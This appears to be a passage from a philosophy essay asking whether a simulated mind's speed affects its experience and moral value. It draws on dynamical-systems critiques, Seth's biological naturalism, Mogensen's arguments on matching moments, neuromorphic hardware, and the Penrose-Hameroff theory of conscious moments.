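A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, follows rules to change symbols on a tape one step at a time. The model specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. If a mind is a computation of this kind, all of Simone's simulations carry out the same computation, and their speed should make no difference to the mind.

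In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected that thinking happens in real time, so a model that gives only the order of events must leave something out. Weiskopf identifies two claims in this objection, one of which is that a mind is in a new state at practically every instant because the brain is always changing physically. He replies that a physical change need not be a mental one. For example, a neurotransmitter can drift slightly farther across the gap between two neurons while the person keeps thinking the same thought.

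The other claim is that the timing of events always matters to how a mind works. Scott Kelso's experiments, in which people move both index fingers back and forth to a metronome, are a good example. At slow rates people can move their fingers either in step or in opposition, but speeding up the metronome past a certain rate is enough to make them suddenly prefer one pattern strongly. However, their nerves and muscles do not speed up with the metronome. If the shift normally came at two cycles a second, someone whose whole body ran a thousand times faster should make it at two thousand cycles a second.

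Van Gelder and Port wanted to replace computational models of the mind with dynamical ones, which use differential equations to describe continuous change. The rescaling argument for a uniform speed-up also uses differential equations, and it works for any speed-up factor k. Dynamical models therefore give a good reason to think that relative timing matters, but no reason to think that absolute duration does.

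Defenders of computational models, including Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, answer that researchers can add timing to them. For example, if a task takes 20 steps in a model and researchers separately assume that each step takes 5 milliseconds, they can predict a total of 100 milliseconds and test it. Pylyshyn used reaction times more cautiously, to choose between two procedures that give the same answers. The one with more steps should take longer. A uniform speed-up would divide both times by k, so the same procedure would still take longer.

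Mogensen concludes that a model of consciousness without time in it is presumably incomplete, so people should not infer from it that elapsed time is irrelevant. This criticism is fair, but the model might leave out something that experience depends on, or it might leave out only when the experience happens. The argument from organisation would survive in the second case, and the fact that experience takes time does not rule that case out.

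### Seth on brains, computers and time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, Seth argues that an algorithm would be the same even if there were "a microsecond or a million years" between two of its steps. A living thing cannot pause arbitrarily in this way, because it must continually maintain itself against decay. Seth therefore describes brain activity as anchored in continuous time. He adds that experience flows and does not jump from one state to the next.

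Seth uses the example of a million-year pause to argue against the idea that digital computation is enough for consciousness. He does not claim that experience needs any particular number of milliseconds. The pause also differs from a uniform slow-down, because it greatly lengthens one interval and leaves the others unchanged. A supporter of the relative-timescale view can therefore agree that such a pause might disrupt experience.

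Seth also argues that simulating something does not usually create it. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain may likewise not be conscious. If he is right, Simone's simulations have no experiences at any speed, even the speed at which she lived. Her case changes both what the mind is made of and how fast it runs, so isolating the effect of speed requires comparing two runs on the same machine, or two living brains.

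Two living brains would be hard to keep in proportion. Nitric oxide, one of the examples in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, is a signalling molecule that spreads freely through the membranes of nearby cells. The typical distance that a diffusing molecule travels grows with the square root of the time:

distance ∝ √time

If neurons fired a thousand times faster while nitric oxide diffused as before, it would spread only about 1/32 as far between firings. Electromagnetic fields, which Seth also considers possibly relevant, cannot travel faster than light. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism, so those by-products would also have to build up faster.

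A uniform speed-up preserves the proportions between durations by definition, but it may be impossible to speed up a real brain uniformly. If someone sped up most of a brain and the person lost consciousness, the cause might be a process that had fallen out of step with the rest, as when the cooled canaries' syllables broke up.

### Experiences that last as long as their objects

On the extensional model, an experience stretches over time along with what it presents, which may seem to favour the absolute-timescale view. Suppose a listener hears a one-second tone. On the strictest version of the model, the experience lasts a second because the tone seems to last a second. In a brain running a thousand times faster, the corresponding experience would last only a millisecond. If it still presented a tone as lasting a second, the experience would be shorter than the tone seemed.

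In a uniform speed-up, the tone is shortened along with the listener's experience of it. Both last a millisecond, and she still says the tone lasted a second. It is unsettled whether the tone sounds as long to her as a one-second tone sounds to an ordinary listener. It should sound shorter if people directly perceive absolute durations, but just as long if they perceive only how long things last relative to one another, as Phillips holds.

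The extensional model therefore supports the absolute-timescale view only if we also assume that people perceive absolute durations. Lee, who rejects the model, notes that its supporters could also distinguish how long an experience feels from how long it lasts by the clock. A weaker principle, that an experience of change must itself change, is compatible with running a mind faster. A melody that the fast listener hears in three milliseconds still has earlier and later notes, and her experience of it still has earlier and later parts.

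### Matching the moments of two lives

Many people feel that Simone's pains and pleasures would matter equally at any speed. They might argue that neither she nor her copies could tell from the inside which life they were living. Mogensen replies that this comparison requires matching moments in one life with moments in the other. Half an hour after the start, the person in the hour-long simulation is middle-aged, while Simone was a newborn, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. If one instead matches age 40 with age 40, the experiences are indistinguishable, but Mogensen thinks this choice already assumes that subjective time is what counts. Matching by the clock would likewise assume that clock time is what counts.

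The best reply to the charge of circularity is to define the matching without mentioning subjective time. Every simulation runs the same program, so one can pair the moments at which two simulations reach the same step. The rescaling argument does this when it pairs the copy's state at time t with the original's state at time kt. The causal relations between states determine the pairs, regardless of how long anyone thinks the states feel. This does not prove that the two lives are equally valuable, because someone could accept the pairs and still maintain that the slower life contains more pleasure and pain.

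Another defence requires no special way of matching moments. Two experiences would count as indistinguishable if there were at least one way of pairing their moments so that nobody could tell the members of a pair apart. As a counterexample, Mogensen imagines a mind that exists for one second in constant pain, with no memory beyond the few milliseconds of its specious present, and then the same mind existing for two seconds in the same pain. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t of the longer one, much as Lee paired the moments of a 5-minute and a 15-minute pain. The two minds feel exactly the same at every pair of moments, yet the two-second pain seems worse because it lasts twice as long.

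However, the longer pain comes from the same mind running at the same speed for longer, so twice as much happens in it, while the same amount happens in Simone's fast and slow simulated lives. If the mind's memory covers 5 milliseconds, for example, its contents turn over 200 times in the shorter pain and 400 times in the longer one. A supporter of the relative-timescale view can insist that two experiences match only if the processes behind them match step by step, as they do in Simone's lives but not in the two pains.

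In the online forum discussion *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) measures value in this way. He thinks that running a 20-step algorithm for happiness matters equally at any speed. Mogensen's two-second pain would test this only if it came from the one-second mind running at half speed. The two sides disagree about whether that pain would be worse.

This reply assumes that the mind goes through a series of steps. Suppose instead that a mind could be in pain just by staying in one unchanging state. Speeding it up would have no effect, because multiplying a zero rate of change still gives zero, and one second of this pain would differ from two only in clock time. Human pain is probably not like this, since it seems to depend on neurons that keep firing.

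Even if clock time affects how bad a pain is, it doesn't have to affect what the pain feels like. It is worse for two people to be in pain than one, although neither person's pain feels different because of the other's. A slower pain might likewise be worse because there is more of it, even though it feels the same. Mogensen allows that all of Simone's lives feel alike to her. If his rebuttals succeed, they undermine a claim about the value of her experiences, but they don't support the view that running her faster would change or end those experiences.

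*The Subject in Subjective Time* uses a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* to defend the opposite view of value. You wake up in an arcade, and someone lifts a headset off you and asks for a turn. Your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Few people would readily accept that all their joy and suffering counted for only those few minutes. The draft compares this with an equally short game that only implants false memories of decades. The compressed life seems to matter much more, because its events really happened to the player. But the draft admits that no single moment of the compressed life explains its greater value, and that the author is more sure of the conclusion than of any principle offered for it.

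### A thousand times faster

In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky consider a simulated brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original and sees the world through a camera. If somebody drops a coffee mug, the simulated person can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before it lands. They ask whether a four-year prison sentence for such a person should mean four years by the clock, which she would experience as 4,000 years, or four years of her own experience, which would pass in about a day and a half.

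Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, already run about this fast. BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, has circuits that follow the equations of biological neurons with time constants about a thousand times shorter, so a trace that fades over 10 milliseconds in a neuron fades over about 10 microseconds on the chip. Nobody has shown that these small networks have any experience, but they physically run neural dynamics at k = 1,000.

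In a human mind running a thousand times faster, a 100-millisecond integration window would shrink to 0.1 milliseconds, and Pöppel's three-second present to three milliseconds. The table shows how events in an unchanged world would reach the fast brain.

| Event in the ordinary world | Clock time | Equivalent time for the fast brain |
|---|---|---|
| One frame of video at 60 frames a second | 17 ms | 17 seconds |
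| A mug falling 80 centimetres | 0.4 seconds | Almost 7 minutes |
| The gap between beats in dance music at 120 beats a minute | 0.5 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
| A short spoken sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| A night's sleep for somebody else | 8 hours | 11 months |

To someone whose brain ran a thousand times faster than normal, ordinary speech would be mostly too low to hear. Most of the energy in speech lies below 8,000 hertz, which relative to the fast brain would become 8 hertz, below the range of human hearing. The brain could not easily compensate by lengthening its integration windows, since those in the auditory cortex barely change even when speech slows down threefold. To understand a speaker, the fast person would have to record the speech and play it back a thousand times faster. Vision would suffer too, just as a camera collects a thousandth of the light when its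 exposure is a thousandth as long.

*Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* stresses that minds, bodies and surroundings share the same time, so each can influence the others as events unfold. People rely on this when they dance to music. A fast brain could calculate when the next beat was due, but it could hardly feel a rhythm with eight minutes between beats. Its experience would therefore be very unlike an ordinary person's. Both views of timescale predict this difference, because it comes from a mismatch between the brain and everything around it.

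If the environment sped up by the same factor, the mismatch would disappear. The sentence would take three milliseconds and sound normal, and the mug would fall in 0.4 milliseconds but seem to fall at its usual speed. This is easiest to arrange in a virtual world. In one demonstration with BrainScaleS-2, a processor on the chip ran a simple version of the video game *Pong* so that the game would be fast enough for the artificial neurons playing it.

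A physical body would not survive a thousandfold speed-up. If all its movements took a thousandth of the time, speeds would rise a thousandfold and accelerations a millionfold. A hand that normally moves at 1 metre a second would move at 1,000, about three times the speed of sound. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so they would need to carry them at 100 kilometres a second, which is still far below the speed of light. At a speed-up of about three million, however, a brain of the same size would need signals as fast as light. This limits how fast a given brain could run, though a smaller one could run faster, and it does not imply that experience itself needs a minimum time.

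### Conscious moments set by gravity

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have a theory in which a constant of nature does help to determine how long a conscious moment takes. In quantum physics, an object can be in a superposition, which means roughly that it is in two or more states at once, such as two slightly different positions. Penrose proposes that gravity makes a superposition unstable, so that it collapses into a single state by itself after a time of about

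τ ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the arrangements of mass in the superposed states differ. Superpositions collapse sooner when they involve more mass or displace it farther. Penrose and Hameroff believe that such superpositions build up in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, and that each suitably organised collapse is a moment of consciousness.

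They have often used 25 milliseconds as an example, which is one cycle of a 40-hertz brain rhythm. The energy would then be

E ≈ ħ/τ ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules

A larger superposition would collapse sooner, so 25 milliseconds is not a universal minimum. But speeding up the signals between neurons would not by itself speed up the collapses. Reducing the collapse time from 25 milliseconds to 25 microseconds would require E to be a thousand times greater, with much more matter in superposition or the matter displaced farther. The fast brain would then differ from the original in more than speed, and Penrose and Hameroff suggest that a larger E makes an experience more intense. They also reject the premise that experience depends only on functional organisation. On their theory, an ordinary digital simulation of Simone would lack the necessary collapses and so would not be conscious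 at any speed.

Few neuroscientists or physicists accept the theory. The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet, and collisions with surrounding molecules should destroy a superposition long before gravity could act. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Even the longest is more than a hundred billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled their theory correctly, and estimated 10 to 100 microseconds. This is still at least 250 times too short, although they argued that structures in the cell could protect superpositions for longer.

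Physicists have also tested the idea of gravitational collapse. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that they had searched deep underground in Italy for the faint radiation that some versions of the idea predict. They found too little to support the simplest version and ruled it out, but Penrose's own proposal does not necessarily involve such radiation.

Supporters point to a 2024 experiment in which rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This is some evidence that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work. But the drug could have this effect through ordinary chemistry, and the experiment did not test whether quantum collapses occur in the brain or how long they take.
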